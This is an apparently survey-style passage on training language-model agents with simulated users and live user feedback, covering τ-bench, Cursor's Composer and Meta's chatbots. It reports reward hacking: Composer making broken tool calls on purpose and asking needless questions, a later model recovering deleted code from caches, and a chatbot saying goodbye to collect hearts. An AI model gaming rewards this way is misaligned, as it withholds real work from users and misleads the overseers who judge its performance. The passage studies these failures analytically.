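The simulator first needs a goal that the policy can't see, so that the policy has something to find out. In τ-bench, a set of airline and retail customer-service tasks that preceded τ²-bench, the simulator gets a written description of what the customer wants and under what conditions. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) takes its goals from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. A language model reads each conversation and summarises what the person was trying to do. Some simulators also get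 a profile with traits such as impatience.

A language model writes the simulated user's turns. Researchers usually instruct an ordinary assistant model to act as a user, which they call role-playing. Alternatively, they fine-tune a model on recorded conversations to predict the person's next message instead of the assistant's.

The conversation ends when the simulator writes an end marker or the number of exchanges reaches a limit. Suh and colleagues set the limit at five, enough for 91% of the conversations in WildChat.

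The reward can come from several places. τ-bench compares the final state of the airline's or shop's database with the expected one and gives 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Suh and colleagues use two language models to score each finished conversation from 0 to 10 against a rubric. These models are given the hidden goal, so they can check whether the policy met it. The simulator can also rate the policy.

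UserRL (Qian and colleagues, 2025) is a framework that trains agents in conversations with simulated users. According to *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), the UserRL paper examines how the results depend on which simulator is used, how whole conversations are scored and how rewards are assigned to turns. Several later projects borrow UserRL's tasks or use it as a baseline.

Simulators remove most of the limits of training against people. The hypothetical run in the second section needed about 1.5 million human replies, or 32,000 hours of people's time. At 50 tokens per reply, a simulator would write about 77 million tokens. One GPU generating 600 tokens per second, as in the third section, could do that in about 36 hours, not counting the time to read the policy's messages. The software can also reset the simulator between rollouts.

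However, training with a simulated user optimises the model for the simulator rather than for people. The policy-gradient update works with any partner, but it increases the return averaged over that partner's replies. The simulator's reply probabilities, p̂(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), replace those of people, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Even small differences between a simulator and a person add up over a conversation. Suppose the simulator replies as a person would have 95% of the time. After six replies, 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26% of conversations have gone differently. Many of these differences may not matter, but some change which turn is best. In the example of the request with two readings, asking was better than guessing only if the user was patient. If the simulator is patient and people aren't, the policy learns to ask when it should guess.

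### How simulated customers differ from people

To measure such differences, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, and the agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. For GPT-4o, a common choice of simulator, they found:

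| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When the agent refused a request, people complained, while simulators tended to politely suggest an alternative. Some simulators also supplied more information than people did. UserLM-8b, a model fine-tuned on user messages, gave 4.8 identifiers (such as names and numbers) per turn, compared with 2.6 for people. These counts are approximate because they rely on word lists and text patterns.

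Most general-purpose simulators made the agent's work easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The four specialised simulators in the study made its work harder. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

Phan and colleagues report an even larger gap. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, success rates were 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading commercial models played the customer, compared with 63.6% for people. But the figure for people is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues obtained with GPT-5.2. If it comes from the same conversations, part of the gap is due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent than GPT-5.2.

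The error also depends on which people the simulator replaces. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria have worked through τ-bench's retail tasks too. Simulators were worse substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English than for the other participants. They also made moderately difficult tasks look too easy and difficult ones too hard. The agent's success rate with simulated users varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

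It's unclear how to fix this with better instructions. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The people in the study were paid to play customers, so they may have been more patient than someone who has really lost a booking.

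### Whose verdict becomes the reward?

After each conversation, the participants also rated the agent. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations more favorably on most aspects of the experience, and it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale's range. But it was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the task had succeeded.

The database check was no better at measuring what people thought. They considered the task successful in 71% of the conversations that failed the check and about 67% of those that passed, so the check's result barely predicts the customer's opinion.

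τ-bench's check is still useful because it tests whether the agent changed the right record, which a customer can't see. However, some of its expected answers are wrong, and training on the check alone doesn't reward a policy for explaining a refusal clearly or avoiding tiresome questions. A policy trained on a language model's ratings may learn to write in a way that people find robotic.

All of these comparisons used a fixed agent, so they test simulators for evaluation, not for training. An inflated success rate need not distort training. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so if a simulator raised every rollout's reward by the same amount, the advantages would stay the same. Training is distorted when the simulator changes which of two turns earns more reward. For example, if simulated customers volunteer every detail, training gives the policy no incentive to ask for missing ones.

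Easy customers also waste rollouts, because a group in which every rollout succeeds gives GRPO no learning signal. If every task were equally hard, 2.7% of groups of eight rollouts would be like this at a success rate of 63.6%, and 13% would be at 77.8%.

### Training with one simulator and testing with people

Suh and colleagues tested the effect on training directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter assistant several times with the same judges and algorithm, changing only the simulator. Each simulator in the main comparison was built from the same 14-billion-parameter model.

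They then tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real conversations. Each request has a checklist of about 11 things a good reply should do. Three language models, none of which had been used in training, graded the replies.

| Simulator used in training | Checklist items met | Preferred to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
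| Role-playing | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing after a real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing with varied personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on people's messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over plain role-playing was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics or programming, where a good reply depends less on what the user is like.

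Using a more capable model to role-play users didn't help much. With personas, replacing the simulator with a newer model of the same size changed the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 61.3% to 60.0%, and a newer model with 32 billion parameters brought it to 63.3%. Using a larger fine-tuned simulator helped more. The win rate was 67.9% with 7 billion parameters, 68.4% with 14 billion and 75.0% with 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suggest that a better role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model imitates people more closely.

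Finally, 283 people used the assistants to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose one at every turn, and continued from it for at least five turns. They chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator over the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and over the one trained with plain role-playing 57.3% of the time. They chose the assistant trained with plain role-playing over the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, so that training had no detectable effect on their choices.

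This is the best evidence so far that the choice of simulator matters to people, but it has two gaps. The human study included only the simplest role-playing simulator, which was also the weakest on WildBench, so people might have noticed an improvement if the study had included a simulator with personas. Both tests also judged individual replies. In WildBench, the assistant writes one reply to a recorded conversation, and in the human study, both assistants continued from whichever reply the person had just chosen. Neither test shows how a conversation would have gone if one assistant had written all the replies.

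### Building simulators that react, decide and judge like people

A simulator fine-tuned on old conversations learns how people replied to old assistants. But a policy changes during training and may soon write messages unlike any in the simulator's data. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a way to test whether a simulator can handle such messages.

Researchers at Google collected over 4,000 conversations in which people shopped for clothes. Without knowing it, each shopper got either a helpful agent or one designed to misread requests and return poor search results. Afterwards, the shoppers reported how satisfied or frustrated they had been at each turn. The researchers then built simulators using only the conversations with the helpful agent and had the simulators talk with the bad one.

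A simulator given only general instructions stayed polite and patient. Two others, one fine-tuned on the conversations and one that looked up similar examples at every turn, became noticeably more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, as people had. This is encouraging for training, although a classifier could still tell that nearly all the simulated conversations were artificial. Meshi and Goldman leave training an assistant on these simulators to future work.

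A simulator may also write like a person without making the same decisions. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used customer-service chats in which a company wants the user to leave contact details. Real users did so 51% of the time, while the rate for general-purpose models playing those users ranged from 6% to 80%.

Fine-tuning made the simulator's text much more natural but barely helped with the decision whether to leave contact details. Annotators who had to pick the human conversation from a pair were right more than 98% of the time when the other conversation came from a general-purpose model, and 62% of the time when it came from the fine-tuned simulator. The fine-tuned simulator left contact details in only about 12% of its conversations.

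TRACER adds a stage that trains the simulator itself with reinforcement learning. A language model first rates the user's interest at every turn of the real chats. The simulator is then rewarded for matching the real user's final level of interest and for following a similar pattern of rises and falls, even if one conversation moves faster than the other. After this stage, the simulator left contact details 50.5% of the time, and annotators picked the human conversation 49.5% of the time, no better than chance.

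TRACER's rankings of assistants were also close to people's. People played the users in 100 of the situations, and seven assistants were ranked by how often those users left contact details. This ranking had a correlation of 0.955 with TRACER's. But none of the seven had been trained to get contact details out of TRACER. A simulator can rank existing assistants well and still have weaknesses that a policy would find after thousands of attempts. Chen and colleagues mention training only as a future use.

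Two other projects did train assistants. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simulator that writes a private note evaluating each of the assistant's replies before it responds. The note contains a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and judgments about whether the assistant followed the instruction and whether to criticise it. Real chats contain no such notes, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from what people wrote next, and the simulator learned from these inferred notes.

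A 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings of 909 conversations had a correlation of 0.38 with people's ratings, compared with 0.24 for a role-playing model of the same size. At 27 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.34, so most of the simulator's advantage had disappeared.

Naous and colleagues used these ratings as the reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, which raised the share of WildBench checklist items it met from 28.8% to 41.4%. Training with the same simulator but a separate judge raised it to 41.1%. Dropping the judge cut computation by more than half, a clearer benefit than the 0.3-point difference in score.

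The choice of simulator made little difference here. With a separate judge, role-playing gave 39.8% and ordinary fine-tuning 40.6%, a much smaller gap than Suh and colleagues found. Starting every conversation with a real opening message may explain part of this, because that change alone raised the score of Suh and colleagues' role-player by three points. The simulators here were also smaller. The benefit of fine-tuning on people's messages evidently depends on the rest of the set-up.

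Phan and colleagues combined several of these ideas in MIMESIS, a simulator with 4 or 9 billion parameters. They first trained it to continue real conversations as the user. They then used a dataset in which people had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply, so another model didn't have to guess these thoughts. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward the simulator for 13 habits found in those conversations, such as changing the requirements midway or failing to answer a clarifying question. The simulator lost reward if it described a habit instead of acting it out.

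One agent was trained with the 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS as the simulated user, and another with GPT-5.5. Both were tested on eight sets of tasks with nine other simulators. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with each of the nine, and averaged 29.5 compared with 26.1 for the other agent.

The simulator's private thoughts can also provide feedback on individual turns. After a conversation, a coaching model reads the simulator's thought and next message and writes a short note on how the agent's reply could have been better. The trainer then computes the probability of each token in that reply twice, with and without the note in the context, and gives the token the weight

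σ( β · [ log π(token | conversation, note) − log π(token | conversation) ] )

in an additional imitation term, where β sets the sensitivity. With β = 1, a token that the note makes twice as likely gets a weight of 0.67, and one that it makes half as likely gets 0.33. This raised the average score to 31.1. The agent doesn't see any notes once training is over.

### Are difficult users better training partners?

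Simulators are too cooperative, so making them more difficult may help. MIMESIS is more difficult and trains better agents than GPT-5.5 does, but the improvement may not be due to its difficulty, because it also differs from GPT-5.5 in size, training data and writing style. Bao and colleagues kept a cooperative simulator's goals and knowledge the same and changed only what the agent saw. They deleted random sentences from the simulator's replies and left a marker saying that something was inaudible. The simulator had no information that anything was missing.

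They trained agents with complete replies, with 20% or 40% of sentences deleted, with a mixture, and with a curriculum that rose from 0% to 40%. With ordinary GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter agent had these success rates on the booking tasks in ToolWOZ:

| Replies during training | Tested with complete replies | Tested with 40% of sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% deleted | 84.0% | 77.1% |
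| 40% deleted | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| Mixture | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Curriculum | 86.5% | 75.4% |

Training with incomplete replies scored at best about three points higher than training with complete ones, which is within the 6.1-point spread between repeated runs. On the shop tasks in τ²-bench, training with 40% deleted scored slightly lower on incomplete replies (39.2% vs. 41.2%) and clearly lower on complete ones (47.1% vs. 53.9%).

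The request with two readings suggests one reason. If 40% of answers to the clarifying question get lost and the policy then has to guess, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.71, so its lead over guessing shrinks from 0.25 to 0.11. With equally noisy rewards, the policy needs about five times as many conversations to detect the smaller lead. If more than about 71% of answers get lost, guessing becomes better, and the policy learns to stop asking.

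Making the agent ask more didn't help either. When Bao and colleagues told it that replies might be incomplete, it asked for the missing part five times as often, but success hardly changed. They also revisited 150 conversations in which a needed detail seemed to have been lost. Restoring the original reply raised success by 11 points. A single request to repeat the reply at that point recovered 41% of this gain, though only 25% in the 105 cases that passed a later check. Asking every time anything went missing recovered just 12%, so the agent needed to recognise which missing details mattered.

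Bao and colleagues' method, which compares turns from similar situations, did better than GRPO when replies were incomplete, but most of that improvement didn't require training on incomplete replies. After training with complete replies, the smaller model reached 72.9% and the larger one 80.8% on ToolWOZ with 40% of reply content deleted. Training with deletions added 3.9 and 0.7 points respectively, both within the spread between runs.

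UserRL's way of computing advantages did much worse than GRPO when replies were incomplete. When the larger agent was trained and tested with complete replies, it scored 86.1% with UserRL's method and 85.5% with GRPO. With 40% deleted in both training and testing, it scored 59.1% with UserRL's method and 74.8% with GRPO. An algorithm that works well with a simulator that gives complete replies may therefore be a poor choice for training agents to talk to people who leave things out.

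These results are evidence against the idea that any extra difficulty makes a simulator better for training. They are less informative about realistic difficulty, because people who leave out a detail don't point out that it's missing, and they may supply it if someone asks the right question.

### Detecting a policy that has learned the simulator

A policy can earn reward by exploiting a habit that the simulator has and people don't. Suppose a simulator always lists every remaining detail when the policy writes "Anything else I should know?" The policy will learn to open with that question and won't learn to ask about dates or budgets. Its reward will keep rising, and a test with the same simulator won't reveal the problem. With real users, the policy will often miss those details because most people will answer "no".

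The obvious test is to change the simulator and see how much of the improvement remains. Suh and colleagues did this with the plain role-playing simulator, the fine-tuned one, and a second fine-tuned one that they had built from later conversations and kept out of training. Their judges' scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, rose by these amounts over the untrained assistant:

| Partner in the test | Trained with role-playing | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
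|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | +20.0 | +20.2 |
| Fine-tuned | +12.0 | +21.6 |
| Second fine-tuned | +11.9 | +21.7 |

The assistant trained with a role-player lost about 40% of its improvement when tested with a different kind of user. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator lost almost none, even when tested with the role-player, which was new to it. In a similar comparison, an assistant trained with a role-player that continued from a real opening message fell further behind as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator grew longer, but the gap stayed about the same with the simulator it had trained with.

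Changing the simulator between training and testing still isn't enough to show an improvement that people would notice. With a new simulator, the assistant trained with role-playing scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, but people saw no difference between the two. The same judges had scored both training and this test, so some of those 12 points may come from learning what the judges liked. On WildBench, with new judges, the improvement was only 2.5 percentage points. A sound test therefore changes both the simulator and the judges, and then has people evaluate the assistants.

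Of the studies covered here that trained assistants, only this one tested them with people. Phan and colleagues changed the simulator nine times but didn't test the agents with people. Naous and colleagues used WildBench, which has real requests but no live user. Bao and colleagues varied how many sentences were missing and kept the simulator the same.

Testing with people takes far fewer people than training with them. Suh and colleagues needed about 90 participants, each making five or more choices, to compare two assistants. Developers could repeat such a test several times during a training run, and also use it to check whether the simulator is still realistic as the policy changes.

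They could also rely less on the simulator by starting from real conversations and simulating only the next few turns, as Suh and colleagues suggest. In the example with 5% differences per reply, only 10% of conversations would have diverged after two simulated replies, compared with 26% after six. But this training doesn't reward a turn whose benefit appears only after the simulation ends.

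## Can a model learn from the people who already use it?

When a product has many users, training doesn't have to wait for any one person to reply. Thousands of conversations are under way at once, nobody is paid to take part, and the trainer can use whichever conversations have finished. If people take an hour to reply instead of a minute, their conversations finish later, but just as many finish per hour. The machines that generate the replies also stay busy serving customers.

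Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in language models, began with a simple case, its Tab model. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). At that rate, it takes under a minute to receive 256,000 requests, the number of conversations in the hypothetical run with paid partners.

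Jain illustrates the reward with a model that should show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance, p, is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is then

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15. One with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model does better to show nothing in that case. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, but it also teaches the model when not to make a suggestion. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If usage otherwise stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

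This is close to single-response tuning with live raters. An agent that people direct over several messages is harder to train this way.

### A new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. A person describes a change, and Composer reads files, runs commands, edits the code and reports back. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor trains it on live use. Their reason is that developers can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but not the programmer. One cycle goes as follows:

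1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, to people who use Auto, the setting that leaves the choice of model to the company.
2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
3. Software converts the users' behaviour into rewards.
4. The trainer adjusts all the model's weights.
5. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
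6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, longer than the 87.5 minutes per update in the hypothetical run, but each cycle uses far more data.

Cursor deploys each new version and collects fresh conversations before the next update. Jackson and colleagues say this short cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, meaning that the version being trained wrote the messages it learns from. They warn that older data would make training harder and could push a behaviour past the point where it helps. If Cursor still updated the model every five hours but deployed it only once a week, the last update of the week would use conversations from a version more than 30 updates old.

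They also say that the training signal is noisy even with fresh data, so they need large batches to make progress. For example, suppose 10% of conversations contain a dissatisfied message, and a better version reduces this share by 3.13%, to 9.69%. Each version would need about 72,000 conversations before the difference was twice its standard error.

The 3.13% is one of Cursor's own results. In A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions, training on live use changed Composer 1.5 as follows:

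- The agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often.
- Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.
- Latency, the time users wait for the model, fell by 10.3%.

The improvements are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or starting values. The first two measures are also close to what the training rewards, since part of the reward comes from the model's edits. They show that the training changed the behaviour Cursor was tracking, but they are weaker evidence that the code was better.

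### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Composer learned two ways to avoid a bad score. One arose from how Cursor handled invalid tool calls. To read a file or run a command, the model has to write a tool call in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so they had no effect on the update.

Suppose a successful attempt earns 1 and a failed one −1, and the model has a 30% chance of solving a task. A proper attempt is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. If the model makes a broken call instead, the example is discarded, which has the same effect on average as a reward of 0. Training therefore makes broken calls more likely on any task that the model would probably fail, even though it never rewards them. Composer began to write broken calls deliberately on such tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples and giving them a negative reward.

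In the other hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky, because it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it hadn't written. Cursor wanted it to ask about ambiguous requests, but a quirk in the reward function meant the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

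In the example of the request with two readings, asking was the right move because the user's answer raised the chance of success from 60% to 95%. Composer's questions could have an advantage even if the answers didn't raise the chance of success. If the reward is 1 for a good edit, −1 for a bad one and 0 for a question, then asking has a higher expected reward than any edit with less than a 50% chance of success. If the answer doesn't help, the policy faces the same choice on its next turn and asks again.

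Scoring the whole conversation solves this only if the reward counts a missing edit as a failure. If a conversation that ends without the requested edit scores 0, the model can still do better by asking endless questions than by attempting a risky edit.

### Do users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, including flaws in how the company collects and processes data. But they argue that hacks are harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users complain if their problem isn't solved, so each attempted hack effectively produces a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

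That condition fails in a reward hack. Users can expose a hack only if they notice the fault and react in a way that someone measures. A programmer may keep an edit with a hidden security flaw for months, and the edit then counts as a success. The people who played customers in τ-bench often considered a task successful when it had failed the database check. Even Cursor's problem with clarifying questions was discovered because the company was monitoring Composer's behaviour.

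Developers can also catch hacks without users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a later model that had to restore features deleted from existing code. It once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache, and another time decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a library's interface. Automated monitoring tools found both workarounds.

Users sometimes give positive feedback to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart that people can attach to a reply from Meta's chatbot, which only about 0.1% of replies receive. Han and colleagues trained a model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart, and used its prediction as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety.

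The predictions looked trustworthy at first. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users actually gave. But none of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts. Han and colleagues then trained two that were, and compared them with a baseline on at least a million prompts each:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
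|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In one example, the version with the lower weight answered a greeting by saying goodbye. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both trained versions were also about half as likely as the baseline to end a reply with a question. Users often give a heart as they close a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Users may well mean the heart as thanks for the whole conversation, but the reward model credits the last message.

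The version with the worst reward hacking scored highest of the three on the live measure. Han and colleagues found the problem by reading its replies. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness, but they haven't tested this.

A later Meta project relied less on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team considered users' reactions too noisy to be the main reward, even after extensive filtering, and relied mostly on trained annotators who compared replies. In the end they used only two predictions of user behaviour, whether someone would continue within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and used them only to select examples for fine-tuning. They call it an open question how to use such signals effectively in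 reinforcement learning.

In seven-day tests with real users, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth. These tests show that Meta can get people to use the product more, but not that the conversations are better for them.

### Reading feedback in the next message

People rarely press a feedback button, but their next message is often informative. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* classified user messages in WildChat and found that 26.5% were retries of a request with a correction or clarification, while only 1.25% expressed praise. After a user's fifth message, corrections and clarifications made up 83% of messages.

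In that paper, the model rewrote its reply in light of the user's correction and was then trained with DPO to prefer the rewrite. In a small human study, ten participants preferred this model's replies to the original model's 72.6% of the time. On real requests from WildChat, the win rate rose by 23.4 points with filtering and only 2.5 without it. The researchers had replaced ChatGPT's replies in the data with new ones from the model they were training, so a user's complaint could refer to a fault that the new reply didn't have.

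Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the rewrite. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each token in the earlier reply. If x is the conversation, yᵢ a token of the reply and o the user's next message, the token's advantage is

Aᵢ = log π( yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens ) − log π( yᵢ | x, earlier tokens ).

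In one example, a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence, and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of continuing after "yes" from 60% to 5%, the token that continues the sentence gets an advantage of −2.5, so training discourages it. In examples where the user's next message was about something else, the advantages were close to zero.

One study used 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Training on them raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3% to 51.9%. A 4-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on difficult maths and programming requests fell from 9.0 to 7.8. With unselected conversations, the larger model's AlpacaEval win rate rose only to 50.7%. All of these were old conversations with other models, so the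 results don't show whether a model can learn from users' responses to it during training.

*WildReward* (2026) extracts 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat to train a reward model. Its developers then use a form of DPO because they found full reinforcement learning expensive and hard to stabilise.

### OpenClaw-RL

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a model while people use it. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer. The training system comes from researchers at Princeton and has no direct connection to OpenClaw's core team (The Decoder, *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*).

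The assistant sends its requests to a server that runs the model. When the user's next message arrives, a judge model reads it together with the assistant's previous turn and assigns a score of +1, −1 or 0. If the message contains a useful correction, the judge also writes a hint of one to three sentences about what the assistant should have done. Scoring and training run separately from the server that answers users, so they don't delay replies.

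The trainer uses the score directly as the advantage, because each request has only one reply and so there is no group average to subtract. The hint works much like the coaching notes in MIMESIS, but the trainer moves the model directly towards the token probabilities the model gives when the hint is in its context.

A poor hint can change those probabilities drastically and destabilise training. The judge therefore writes three hints, and the trainer picks the one that changes the model's most likely tokens least. At each position, the trainer counts how many of the model's four most likely tokens stay in the top four once the hint is added. It also limits the change in any token's log-probability to 1. Without this limit, a hint that raises a token's probability from 1% to 50% would change its log-probability by 3.9.

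Wang and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model and three simulated users. A student wanted homework solutions that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The test counted how many sessions it took before the assistant's first reply satisfied the user three times in a row. The averages over the three users were:

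| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores notes about the user | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Scores and hints together worked better than either alone. But with one model per user, changing the weights was no faster than keeping notes, which requires no training. The preferences were also easy to detect. For example, the student objected to bold text and numbered lists, and the teaching assistant objected to gradings of under 100 tokens. No real users took part, so the experiment is weak evidence about people whose wishes are vague or change from day to day.

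The judge's instructions rest on some questionable assumptions. Every request for a change counts as negative feedback, although a person may ask for a shorter version of a good draft. If the user moves on, the previous turn gets a positive score, even if it contained an error the user didn't notice.

### One turn or the whole conversation?

Most of these systems don't optimise whole conversations:

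| System | Source of the training signal | What the signal evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, Jain | Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | Mainly one suggestion |
| Composer, Jackson and colleagues | Edits and other user behaviour | Unclear, as the reward formula is unpublished |
| Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues | Predicted hearts | One reply |
| Meta's characters, Nie and colleagues | Annotators' preferences, with some predicted user behaviour | One reply |
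| *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* | The user's correction | One reply |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | The user's next message | One reply |
| OpenClaw-RL for personal assistants, Wang and colleagues | The user's next message | One turn |

Scoring a reply by the user's next message captures some of the reply's later effect, which a rater who sees only the reply can't observe. If a user readily answers a clarifying question, the question can get a positive score, as it did in the customer-service training with labelled reactions. But users also answer unnecessary questions. A judge that sees only the answer can't distinguish a question the task needed from one that just postpones a risky edit, and a policy can learn to exploit this, as happened with Composer.

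For tasks with a checkable result, OpenClaw-RL adds the final outcome to the score for each step. On maths problems that required tools, this raised accuracy to 25%, compared with 19% using outcomes alone. Cursor uses a similar mixture to train Composer 2.5. It rewards the complete rollout, and where a particular turn went wrong, it inserts a hint and trains only that turn towards the probabilities the model produces with the hint. Ordinary conversations usually lack a final outcome.

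### What live conversations leave out

A model in live use rarely gets to try again from the same state. Users, like paid partners, can't be reset, and a programmer's code has also changed after the first attempt. An A/B test can show which version does better on average, but not whether a different message on turn three would have saved a particular conversation.

It is also hard to learn from users who leave, because they may have got what they needed or given up. Kleine Buening and colleagues started with 20,000 conversations but couldn't use about 6,000 of them, which had no second user message. OpenClaw-RL also has nothing to score if the user never writes again.

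Ignoring users who leave without complaining can make the worse of two versions look better. Suppose version A fails 30 of every 100 users, of whom 20 complain and 10 leave without complaining. Version B fails 40, of whom 10 complain and 30 leave. Version B is worse but gets half as many complaints. If the 30 also stop using the product, the next round of training won't include them.

Developers can interpret a user's silence as feedback, but the choice of interpretation is partly arbitrary. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's Tab training that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Nie and colleagues treat continuing a chat within ten minutes as a good sign. That may suit conversations with a fictional character, but in WildChat most messages late in a conversation are corrections,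 so a long conversation with an ordinary assistant often means that something has gone wrong.

Users' messages may contain private information or an employer's code. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained on one person's messages may encode that information and become a target for attackers. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and governance. But if a company trains only on messages from users who consent, those users may differ from the rest. For example, organisations with confidential code seem less likely to agree.

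Some users will also try to steer the model. They can praise it for breaking a rule or repeatedly "correct" a right answer. Neither the judge in OpenClaw-RL nor the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues reliably separates such messages from honest feedback. If many people share the model, the resulting update affects everyone else who uses it.

A five-hour cycle depends on users reacting quickly. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, because most interactions are short. They expect agents to work in the background for longer, and users to return every few hours or less often. This would make feedback less frequent but clearer, because the user could judge a finished piece of work.

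The feedback will also be older. If an agent works for eight hours and its user looks at the result twelve hours later, the feedback arrives four cycles after the task began. Cursor could wait for this feedback and update the model less often, or accept stale data. If it trained only on tasks that finish within one cycle, the model would learn mostly from short tasks. With only one verdict on eight hours of work, the trainer would also have to work out which of perhaps hundreds of actions deserved it.

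## What does training models against each other make possible?

The user simulators in earlier sections stayed fixed while the policy learned. Developers can also train both sides of the conversation, so that the partner improves along with the policy and nobody has to keep writing harder tasks. MTPO came close by having its policy compete with a copy of itself, but the two copies held separate conversations, which a judge then compared. In the experiments below, the models mostly respond to each other.

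### A partner that keeps changing

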